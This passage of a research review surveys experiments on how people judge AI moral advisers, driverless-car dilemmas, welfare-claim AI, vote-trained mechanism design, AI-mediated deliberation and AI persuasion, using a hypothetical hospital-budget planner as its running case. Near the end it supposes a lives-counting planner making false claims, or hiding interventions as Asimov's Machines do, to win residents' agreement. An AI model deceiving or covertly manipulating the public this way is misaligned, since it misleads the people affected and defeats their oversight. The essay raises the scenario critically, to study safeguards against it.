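The remaining distrust over instrumental harm was weaker for AI advisers than for human ones. Myers and Everett suggest that people may expect an AI to be utilitarian. Participants were more surprised by rule-based advice from an AI and by utilitarian advice from a human. An AI could then be useful for raising options that a human adviser would not mention for fear of seeming callous. But this result comes from one study, and the first study, which used the same two dilemmas, found no statistically reliable difference of this kind. Participants also trusted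 the AI less overall, so the smaller penalty for recommending harm did not make it more trusted than a human adviser.

Good advice improved an AI's reputation less than a human's. Participants who agreed with a human adviser tended to expect to agree again, but they were more inclined to see their agreement with an AI as a fluke. People might therefore trust an AI planner's eleventh decision less than a human council's, even if the first ten decisions of each had been popular.

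The last two studies examined what sort of adviser people expect an AI to be. In the larger one, 377 people read about James, whose office contains a bomb. A masked man offers to stop the countdown, saving five others, if James kills a random colleague. Participants then read one version in which a woman called Julie replaced James and another in which about 1,000 other people would die if the bomb went off. Four unnamed advisers gave a verdict on each version.

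| Adviser | Kill one to save five | Same choice, but Julie decides | Kill one to save about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never utilitarian | No | No | No |
| Responds to the numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to an irrelevant detail | No | Yes | No |

Participants trusted the second adviser most and the fourth least. They trusted the first and third about equally, so changing the advice when 1,000 lives were at stake did little to increase trust. Participants learned only afterwards that at least one adviser was based on AI. When asked which adviser was most likely to be based on AI, 48.5 per cent chose the one that was always utilitarian, about twice the share expected from guessing. The largest share, 38.2 per cent, thought the adviser who never recommended the killing was most likely to be human.

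Myers and Everett conclude that people may dislike machines making moral decisions partly because they expect machines to be consistently utilitarian, and not because they expect them to be erratic. If so, making the hospital planner more reliable would not remove the aversion. Showing residents that the planner will never do certain things might help more, though the study did not test this with an adviser that participants knew was an AI.

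*Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) challenges the finding that people distrust utilitarians. It re-examines earlier experiments on trust in humans, rather than AIs, who take either side in such dilemmas. Since agreement mattered so much in Myers and Everett's data, a population much more in favour of sacrifice might well trust a utilitarian adviser more.

### A friend, an adviser or a leader

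Myers and Everett describe a 2018 study in which participants judged people who chose the greater good over special obligations to be worse friends but better political leaders. An altruistic objective will count against an AI if people judge it as they would a friend, but could be an advantage if they judge it as they would a leader.

The best evidence about leaders comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in which 23,929 people in 22 countries on six continents judged leaders who took different positions on pandemic dilemmas. One dilemma about impartial beneficence was whether to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good or to reserve it first for the country's own citizens. One about instrumental harm was whether the government could make people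 carry tracing devices to slow the spread of the virus.

Leaders gained trust when they endorsed impartial beneficence and lost it when they endorsed instrumental harm. Everett and colleagues found both effects in the trust people reported (17,591 participants) and in their behaviour in tasks that measured trust (12,638 participants). Michigan State University, where one of the researchers works, summarises the first result as people trusting leaders who try to save the most lives around the world more than leaders who favour their own citizens. A later study of vaccine nationalism, the policy of keeping vaccines for one's own country, found the same thing.

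People distrusted leaders for supporting a compulsory tracing device, even though it might have saved lives and is a much milder imposition than death. An AI planner could therefore lose trust by forcing even a modest burden on some districts for the sake of the rest. The closure imposes such a burden, although it could also win the planner some trust because it counts all districts equally.

These leaders were human, and experiments with AI advisers do not show which role people would give a machine. Myers and Everett thought that an AI adviser might resemble a leader, since people may expect both to be impartial. But impartial advice did not raise trust in their study. That was a weak test, because the advisers were telling Janet and Simon how to treat people close to them. People might want different advice from the same AI if it were advising a minister on medicine.

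*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), another experiment on a classic moral dilemma, found that people thought better of a robot adviser when it recommended what they would expect a robot to do, regardless of what they expected the person it advised to do. The results also suggested that human advisers may look better when they recommend the action that serves the common good, even though people would excuse them for not taking it themselves. So the role of adviser may lead people to expect more concern for the common good than they would from a friend.

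Harriet would judge Russell's household robot, Robbie, harshly as a friend, because he has gone to Somalia to help others when she wants dinner. An AI budget planner has a better chance of being accepted, because residents already expect officials not to favour their own relatives. But the comparison with officials could also count against the AI, because people can remove a leader and may believe that a leader shares their fate, whereas many participants in the Global Dialogues surveys objected that an AI is not affected by its own decisions. None of these experiments gave the same decision to an AI friend, an AI adviser and an AI official, which researchers would have to do to find out which role people assign to AI.

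### The car that would kill its passenger

People may also judge a rule differently when it could sacrifice them. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers.

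A hypothetical town shows why this is a dilemma and not just hypocrisy. Suppose its 1,000 residents have ten crashes a year in which a car must kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians, and no resident is more likely than another to be in either position. These rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. If every car protects its passenger, 50 people die each year and each resident has a 5 per cent risk of death. If every car sacrifices its passenger, ten people die and the risk falls to 1 per cent.

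All the residents are safer if everyone drives a self-sacrificing car. But whatever her neighbours drive, a resident who buys a protective car avoids the 1 per cent risk of dying in her own car, and nearly all of the extra danger falls on other people. If everybody reasons this way, they all buy protective cars and are less safe as a result. The village in the earlier example had a similar problem, because its residents could all gain from a rule and still each want an exemption from it.

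A government could solve the problem by requiring every car to follow the same rule. Yet Bonnefon and his colleagues found that participants disapproved of such a law and would be less willing to buy a car covered by it. If the law put people off driverless cars that were generally safer, it could cause more deaths than it prevented. Most participants could not yet buy the cars the studies asked about, so they were predicting their own behaviour. The studies do show that people can approve of a sacrifice, the first sense of acceptance in this case, while being unwilling to be the person sacrificed.

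Residents cannot choose their own hospital budget as they choose a car, so nobody would be tempted to buy a private exemption from it.

People's reactions to a crash may also depend on whether the driver is a human or an AI. In one experiment in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), participants reported more shame, anger and fear, and less sympathy, towards an AI driver than towards a human one. The researchers take this as evidence that people reserve moral decisions for humans. But participants could also have sympathised with the human driver because they could imagine how terrible it would feel to make that choice, and such sympathy would be weak evidence about who they think has the authority to make it.

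An experiment by Johann Caro-Burnett and Shinji Kaneko found a much smaller difference. In the study, described in Hiroshima University's *Researchers study society's readiness for AI ethical decision making* (2022), 529 people rated a driver's decision in an unavoidable crash that would harm one group or another, using one to five stars. On average, they rated AI and human drivers about the same. But when asked directly whether drivers should be allowed to make such ethical decisions, they were more strongly opposed to AI drivers doing so.

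Caro-Burnett and Kaneko think that participants were partly reporting what they believed society wanted. When the researchers asked people to separate their own opinion from society's, the difference in how they judged AI and human drivers disappeared. If this is right, opposition to AI could be fragile, because many people would be deferring to a majority view that most people don't hold. A poll showing that most people did not mind might then change their answers. Asking people to set society's view aside may instead have encouraged them to sound open-minded.

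A second experiment, with 563 people, compared two ways of introducing the technology. Some participants read that a government had already decided to let cars make ethical decisions, while others could "vote" on whether to allow it. Giving people information and a say improved their ratings of the AI's decisions where they trusted their government and institutions were strong, but having a say lowered ratings where trust was low and institutions were weak. Consultation may therefore give people who already distrust the government a chance to reject the system, instead of winning them over.

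### Advice with the source hidden

People rarely face trolley problems. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, instead used 20 dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered each of them in print. The researchers asked GPT-4, released in 2023, to answer the same letters in a similar style.

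Members of the public, business students and a small panel of clergy and academics who specialise in ethics first judged the quality of the answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the two sources about equally useful, and when they had to choose between two answers, they picked the AI's 57 per cent of the time. The expert panel alone picked the AI's answer 55.5 per cent of the time, but the panel was too small to rule out chance.

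In the main experiment, the researchers divided 642 people at random into three groups.

| What participants saw | What they chose | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

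The jump from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent suggests that good advice can overcome much of people's reluctance. Meincke and colleagues warn, however, that the question also changed. The first group said whom they would rather consult, and the second said which answer was more useful. A person could find the AI's answer more useful and still prefer to talk to a human. The comparison between the second and third groups is cleaner because only the labels differed. Naming the sources reduced preference for the AI's answer by about seven percentage points, a real but small effect.

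For four of the dilemmas, however, people were less likely to choose the AI after they had seen its answer. These letters tended to be less emotional, on topics such as moving someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the readers plainly what to do, while the AI was more abstract. None of the letters in the study involved sacrificing a life. Their writers wanted help with their own problems, which is very different from having an AI decide how much they should give up for others.

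Trust ratings can also exaggerate how far people resist an AI's influence, because people who say they distrust an AI may still do what it suggests. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people advice about everyday choices between helping themselves and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI advisers, but both changed participants' minds equally. Everett also worked on the adviser studies, so the difference between the two results is unlikely to come from a divide between competing research groups.

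### What could reconcile the results

Some of these experiments find strong aversion to AI and others find almost none. Differences in their questions may explain much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | What people judged | How AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray | Whether machines should make moral decisions | People were averse to it |
| Hiroshima University, direct question | Whether drivers should be allowed to make ethical decisions | More opposition to AI |
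| Myers and Everett | How far to trust an adviser | Less trust in AI |
| Meincke and colleagues, sources named | Which answer was more useful | Slightly fewer choices for AI |
| Hiroshima University, star ratings | A decision that a driver had made | No clear difference |

Aversion to AI is clearest when people judge who should decide and weakest when they judge a particular decision. This resembles the distinction between a decision-maker's legitimacy and the quality of its decisions. A resident could rate every one of the hospital planner's decisions highly and still vote against letting it make them. Myers and Everett's question about trust falls in between, because it concerns both the advice participants had read and what the adviser might recommend next.

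The explanation fits the table but does not account for everything. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko trace much of the opposition to people's beliefs about society rather than to a settled view about machines and authority. Malle's participants judged a particular act and still blamed humans and robots differently, though the difference was partly in the robot's favour. Aversion to machines and a higher tolerance for machines that sacrifice people can cancel out in an average, so a researcher who asks for a single star rating may find no difference.

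People with different beliefs can also judge the same system differently. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three experiments, with 804 participants, about an AI that looked for unusual patterns in the decisions of bank managers and judges, such as a manager rejecting many loans to same-sex couples or a judge often ruling against companies in pollution cases. Participants were more willing to act on the AI's finding, and thought the AI fairer, when the finding suited their politics. This held even after accounting for how much they liked AI in general. Residents of the district that loses its hospital may therefore see bias in a planner that the rest of the city considers neutral.

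People's opinions of an AI may also shift with news about other systems. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that when one AI behaved immorally, people thought less of AIs as a whole, whereas one person's immoral act did not lower their opinion of humanity. A scandal involving an AI in another city could therefore damage trust in an AI planner that had done nothing wrong, and aversion measured before the scandal could be a poor guide to aversion afterward.

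As AI systems become more capable, people may both trust them more and fear them more. In nine studies with 3,895 people, Myers and Everett (*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, 2026) found that people infer moral qualities from a machine's intelligence. In two of their pilot studies, participants read that a breakthrough had made an AI much more intelligent, and then rated it as more moral but also more dangerous. Inferring morality from intelligence is risky because a system can be very good at reaching a goal that isn't good. If a city advertised how intelligent its AI planner was, residents might think the planner kinder than it was and also be frightened of it.

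### From an adviser to a planner

In most of these experiments, participants spent a few minutes reading about an unfamiliar adviser and answering questions, whereas residents would live with a planner for years. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) followed 62 American military cadets who did command exercises for three months with help from either a humanoid robot or a human assistant. The cadets then chose between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians in an imaginary war. The option with the fewest deaths saved all the soldiers but killed all the civilians.

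Of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant, 20 changed their answer after it advised them to minimise total deaths, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The cadets seem to have treated the robot's advice much like a person's, but they did not agree very firmly with either recommendation. Because every cadet received advice, the study cannot show how many would have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Cadets also train to follow a chain of command, so they may take advice more readily than the public.

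An adviser also has no power. Janet can reject the AI's advice and stay with her mother, but residents cannot keep their hospital by disagreeing with the planner. This difference could make people much less tolerant of a planner than of an adviser, or it could lead them to judge the planner as they judge other public bodies, mainly by its record and by whether someone can overrule it. Myers and Everett's results cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They also point out that people who rate an AI as trustworthy might not use it when they have a real choice.

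The samples also limit the conclusions. Myers and Everett studied only people in the United Kingdom and, like Meincke and colleagues, recruited them from an online panel whose members are used to answering questions on a screen. The 22-country study sampled much more widely, but it asked about human leaders. It is unknown whether people in most of those countries would also reward an AI for impartiality or punish it for instrumental harm.

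Participants in these experiments were usually bystanders as well, with nothing to lose when they decided what should happen to a baby, a motorcyclist or Janet's mother. Even those who said they would not ride in a self-sacrificing car were only imagining buying one. The 70 per cent who favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas were deciding for strangers, and the figure might be far lower among people who expected to be the one who died.

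## Experiments in which people face the cost, vote on the rule or are persuaded

When a government uses an AI to decide welfare applications, claimants may be paid sooner, but they may also be wrongly refused. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom how many more wrongful refusals they would tolerate in return for faster decisions. Their three studies had 3,249 participants, some of whom were receiving benefits. The choices were hypothetical, but claimants could imagine such a system handling their own applications.

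### Faster decisions and more wrongful refusals

In the first study, 987 Americans, representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity, considered 36 versions of an AI that decided benefit claims. About a fifth said they were claimants. Public servants took eight weeks on average to decide a claim. The AI was one to six weeks faster but made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful refusals. For each version, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

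Among the 506 people who answered for themselves, saving a week raised support for the AI about as much as a 2.4-percentage-point rise in wrongful refusals lowered it. For 10,000 eligible applicants, this means that saving 10,000 weeks of waiting offset 240 more wrongful refusals, or about 42 weeks for each mistake. In the UK study, which concerned a real benefit called Universal Credit, saving a week offset a 5-percentage-point rise in wrongful refusals, or 20 weeks for each mistake. Public servants in that study took only four weeks, so each week saved was a larger share of the wait, which may explain some of the difference.

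When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, UK participants gave it an average of 45.4, slightly on the human side of the scale. Some of the AI's extra speed therefore only offset a preference for humans, so these exchange rates do not show that people accepted the AI.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the first study and 5.7 in the UK. Because claimants made up only a fifth of the American sample, this gap lowers the overall average by little more than one point. Even much stronger disagreement can barely change the average when the group is small. The district that loses its hospital holds 6 per cent of the city's people, so if its residents rated the planner 50 points lower than everybody else, the city's average would fall by 3 points.

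The gap between claimants and non-claimants was much smaller than that, and for some trade-offs it was close to zero. But claimants can gain from the speed as well as lose from the mistakes, whereas the hospital closure harms one district while most of the benefit goes elsewhere. A study of people who could only lose would probably find a wider gap.

A third study, of 800 Americans, helps to explain the claimants' reluctance. Participants chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and error rate, with no human alternative. Claimants gave errors nearly as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things, which non-claimants fail to recognise. If so, a government that accepted more errors in exchange for faster decisions would be giving claimants something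 they value less than other people suppose.

The researchers also asked some participants to answer as a member of the other group would. In the first study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8. In the UK, participants earned an extra 3p for each prediction within five points of the other group's average. Claimants' predictions were less than a point too low on average, while non-claimants' were still 4.2 points too high. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted more accurately if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to become one.

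The third study's results were less clear, because claimants also misjudged how much errors mattered to non-claimants. Still, the UK result suggests that well-meaning representatives, such as a councillor from across the river who tries to speak for the hospital's district, may overstate what residents would accept. Asking the residents directly would be safer.

Telling some UK participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant did not reliably change their preferences, even though they believed it. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that the prospect of an appeal raised trust slightly but did not change claimants' basic objection. Claimants might value a right of appeal more if they had seen an appeal succeed. Participants also said that the versions of the AI they liked least would most reduce their trust in the government, so a council that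 imposed an unpopular AI planner could find its other policies harder to defend.

### People who refuse at any price

Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment to distinguish people who want a better offer from people who would refuse every offer, which an average rating cannot do. They planned to recruit about 1,500 American adults and ask them about either AI judges or autonomous weapons. Half would read about a fully autonomous system, and half about one in which a human authorised or could override each decision.

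Each participant first chooses between human decision-makers and an AI that does equally well. Chan and Kurtis then improve the AI's results in steps, from 1 per cent better to 30 per cent, and offer those who still refuse improvements of up to 100 per cent. They repeat the steps for performance, equal treatment and cost. They call a person who rejects every improvement on all three a "never-switcher". Such a person resembles the villager who would not accept any payment for disturbing the graves, whereas someone who switches at 30 per cent only requires a large improvement.

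The experiment also tests whether opponents of AI will pay to act on their opinion. The researchers committed $100 to an organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in the participant's scenario. Participants who leave the donation unchanged can earn a $0.75 bonus, but doubling or cancelling it forfeits the bonus. Only one participant, picked at random, determines the donation and can receive the bonus. With 1,500 participants, doubling the donation costs each of them an expected twentieth of a cent, so this is a very weak test of how much they would sacrifice.

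The registration, last updated on 18 May 2026, sets out this plan and contains no results. If a large share of people never switch, that would suggest that better performance cannot persuade everyone, although some might refuse a 100 per cent improvement because they don't believe it is real.

### A rule designed to win votes

Voters know more about a rule if they have already lived under it. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play an investment game for real money under two rules, one of them designed by an AI. The players then voted for one of the rules and played again. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

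In each of ten rounds, four players receive coins and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, each coin a player contributes returns 0.4 coins to every player, including her. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping her coins.

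In many groups the players were also unequal, with one receiving ten coins in every round and the other three receiving two, four, six or eight each. Koster and colleagues compared three familiar rules for sharing the fund. For example, if the richer player receives ten coins and contributes five, while the others receive four each and contribute all of them, the 17 coins in the fund grow to 27.2.

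| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of her own coins that each player contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The liberal egalitarian rule gives poorer players credit for contributing all they have, but it gives the richer player little reason to contribute. If the other three contribute everything, she ends the round with 8.8 coins by contributing all ten of hers. If she contributes none, she ends with 10 coins, and each poorer player's return falls from 8.8 coins to 6.4. In the real games, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but richer players' contributions did not rise.

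To look for a more popular rule, the researchers first recorded how people played. They used the records to train neural networks to imitate human players, including how they voted. A reinforcement-learning system then adjusted its rule to win more votes from these virtual players. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added the results to their records and repeated the process.

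The rule that emerged was close to the liberal egalitarian one, because it rewarded players for the share of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It helped players who started with less and penalized those who contributed little of what they had, two ideas usually associated with opposite ends of politics.

In the main test, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the three familiar rules, and then voted. If three of the four players in a group chose a rule, the group had a 75 per cent chance of playing under it again, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. Further tests compared the AI's rule with a rule that an AI had developed with simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and with human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees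 for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won.

| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule developed with self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The AI's rule won every contest overall, but its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small. In the most unequal groups, it won 47.4 per cent of the votes against that rule, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The human referees did badly partly because they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had.

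Players saw the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B", so their votes show which rule they preferred but not whether they thought an AI should be designing rules at all. Because aversion to AI is clearest when people judge who should decide, the AI's rule might have won fewer votes if players had known an AI designed it.

### Winning votes and doing good

The system's objective was to win votes, and the most popular rule may not do the most good. In the village with the lorries, a self-interested majority would have voted against the change that did more good overall, so a system that maximised votes would have left the lorries on the main road.

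The richer player in Koster and colleagues' game had some protection against such a majority, because that player could stop contributing. When starting amounts were unequal, the AI trained with self-interested players paid out mainly to the three poorer players. Real people in the richer position soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody, and the rule lost the vote. The residents of the hospital district could not protect themselves this way, because the planner can spend the health budget elsewhere without their cooperation.

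Koster and colleagues admit their method could favour majorities over minorities. They think this danger is smaller in their game because its minority was rich, and they suggest changing the system's objective to protect minorities, as many laws do. Someone other than the majority would then have to decide how much protection to give. The researchers also say their results are not an argument for an AI government.

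The stakes were also small. A session paid at most £8, including a fixed fee, so losing the vote could cost a player only a few pounds. People who accept losing a vote in a half-hour game with strangers may behave quite differently when they lose their local emergency department.

In later work, researchers have tried to rely less on their own ideas of a good rule. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called HCMD-zero that starts with a random rule. People play two games under it, which turn out slightly differently by chance, and vote for the one they prefer. The system learns from these votes, produces a new rule and tests it on new people. After about seven rounds, it had found a rule that was more popular than strong rivals designed by humans. Success was measured by votes, as with the earlier system.

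Another project, the AI Economist, gave its system a goal closer to altruism. In a simulated economy, artificial workers gathered materials and built houses, and the AI set their taxes to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It chose rates of more than 50 per cent for every income group, and up to 80 per cent for lower earners. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that such a policy would be politically acceptable. The simulated government returned the revenue in equal payments, so low earners could face a high rate and still get back more than they paid, but a real government would have to explain this to voters who had seen the 80 per cent rate first. An earlier version of the project had tested its taxes on human volunteers, with unclear results.

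Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people who know their behaviour will train the system may try to influence it. A player could stop contributing for a while to make the virtual players look less willing to contribute. They add that training an AI on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and elected leaders.

### Statements that a group can endorse

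Some of the same researchers had also built a system for deliberation, the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, small groups used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

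Participants, usually in groups of five, write their opinions privately. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winning drafts. Participants rank these, criticise the most popular one, and rank revised versions. They know an algorithm writes the statements.

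To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received some training and could earn bonuses for popular statements, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

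People's opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller, so a group split four to one scored 60 and a group split three to two scored 20. The score rose by about eight points on average, about as much as if one person in every fifth group had joined the majority. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. It did seem to rise when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

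The system aimed for agreement, but its statements included minority opinions as well as the majority's view. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29 per cent of members, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 per cent. That weight rose to 36 per cent after participants criticised the drafts. Participants' opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

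Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. The participants spent three one-hour sessions online, without the expert witnesses that a citizens' assembly would normally hear. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

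Someone can endorse a group statement without being willing to accept a sacrifice. A resident of the hospital district might endorse a statement that the city should save as many lives as possible while making sure that no district feels abandoned, because the statement leaves out the decision to close her hospital. The researchers also acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes the disagreement fairly rather than because they hold the view it expresses.

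*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that building a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "common ground" in a broader sense that includes a statement of what the group agrees on and what it still disputes. A statement that the residents accept the forecasts but reject the hospital's closure might be more useful to the council than a vague consensus.

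People can also become more tolerant of a disagreement without resolving it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave an AI assistant that suggested messages to one person in a divisive online conversation. Both people became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views, and the other person rated the conversation more highly, but neither changed their position on the policy. This is closer to tolerance without approval, and it doesn't depend on the AI moving anyone's opinion towards a conclusion.

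*Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators do not reduce the effort of reading, writing and coming back as a discussion develops. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That could bring far more residents into a discussion of the health budget, but an agreement among their representatives would show only what software had predicted the residents would accept.

### Out-arguing debate champions

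Other AI systems argue for a conclusion set in advance, unlike the Habermas Machine, which looks for a statement that a group already comes close to sharing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared several leading AI models with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

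In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

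| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for the coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, they had the largest persuasive effect of any human group, but the researchers could not rule out that their improvement was due to chance.

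The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also found that factual detail persuades people, but their results differ on whether tailoring a message to the individual helps.

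In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. An AI can therefore persuade people to make a small altruistic sacrifice, at least when they are free to refuse.

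The effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers contacted participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how people divided a new £1.

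These results come from paid volunteers who agreed to a long exchange of messages with a stranger. A city would struggle to get that much attention from its residents, and a friend or family doctor might persuade them better than a stranger could. But a planner could return to the subject every week, and the researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

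### Agreement that the system helped to produce

Suppose the hospital planner explains its decision to every resident of the district in a private conversation, and a majority then supports the closure. The strength of this evidence that the closure is justified depends on how often the planner would also win a majority for an unjustified one. If it succeeds in 80 per cent of cases when the closure is justified and in 70 per cent when it isn't, a councillor who began with even odds that the closure was justified should now put the probability at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 per cent. An ordinary public meeting that supported 60 per cent of justified closures and 20 per cent of unjustified ones would agree less often than the residents the planner spoke to, but its support would be much stronger evidence and should raise her estimate from 50 to 75 per cent.

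Hackenburg and colleagues' data suggest that persuasive AI may be closer to the first case. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as much as accurate ones. Participants were hardly any more likely to say that the AI had lied or made things up when more of its claims were false. The researchers cite other studies in which chatbots led people to give up conspiracy theories, and some in which chatbots led people to adopt them.

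One reply is that good arguments persuade people too. A resident who opposed the closure because she thought it would save nobody has good reason to reconsider when she learns about the stroke patients, and it hardly matters whether a doctor or a machine told her. Her new view is a short distance from her old one, in Yudkowsky's sense, because she readily agrees once somebody explains the facts. Election campaigns also try to change people's minds, and few people think this makes the winner's votes worthless. The AI in these experiments mostly supplied information, and some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

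Persuasion does not make agreement worthless, as this reply says, but candidates in an election have opponents who can answer them, and voters know each side wants their vote. A planner that talks to each resident privately may face no equally skilled opponent. Even if the district had its own AI advocate, the companies that built the two systems could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

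An altruistic objective would not make the planner more careful about how it wins agreement. By its own figures, each year of delay leads to a net loss of twenty lives in the city, so a system that counted only lives would have a reason to make whatever claims would end the protests soonest, true or false. The Machines in Asimov's story kept their interventions secret for a similar reason. To prevent such deception, the design would need something else, such as a strict rule against it or an outside body that checks every claim.

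The council could test how far agreement depends on the merits of the case by randomly assigning residents to hear the same AI argue either for or against the closure. If the AI moves opinion by 13 points whichever side it argues, its success is almost no evidence for or against the closure. If it moves people 13 points in favour but only 3 points against, the case for closing the hospital is probably more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their AI argued only one position on each topic, which the debaters had selected because they expected to argue it well.

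The council could also wait. If opinion about the closure changed as it did in the experiments, a resident who rated it 45 out of 100 would rate it about 58 after talking to the planner and about 47 some months later. A council that acted on the higher rating could close the hospital with the district's apparent support, then find by the following spring that most of that support had gone and the staff had already taken other jobs.

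## What costly public policies and new technologies show about acceptance

The AI's effect on opinion in those experiments mostly wore off within months. Taxes, tolls and waste dumps impose lasting costs, whether or not anyone has persuaded people to accept them. Governments have often imposed such costs for a common good, and in several cases pollsters recorded opinion before and after. Humans rather than an AI made these decisions, but the losses were real, and the people who bore them had time to organise, adapt or lose interest.

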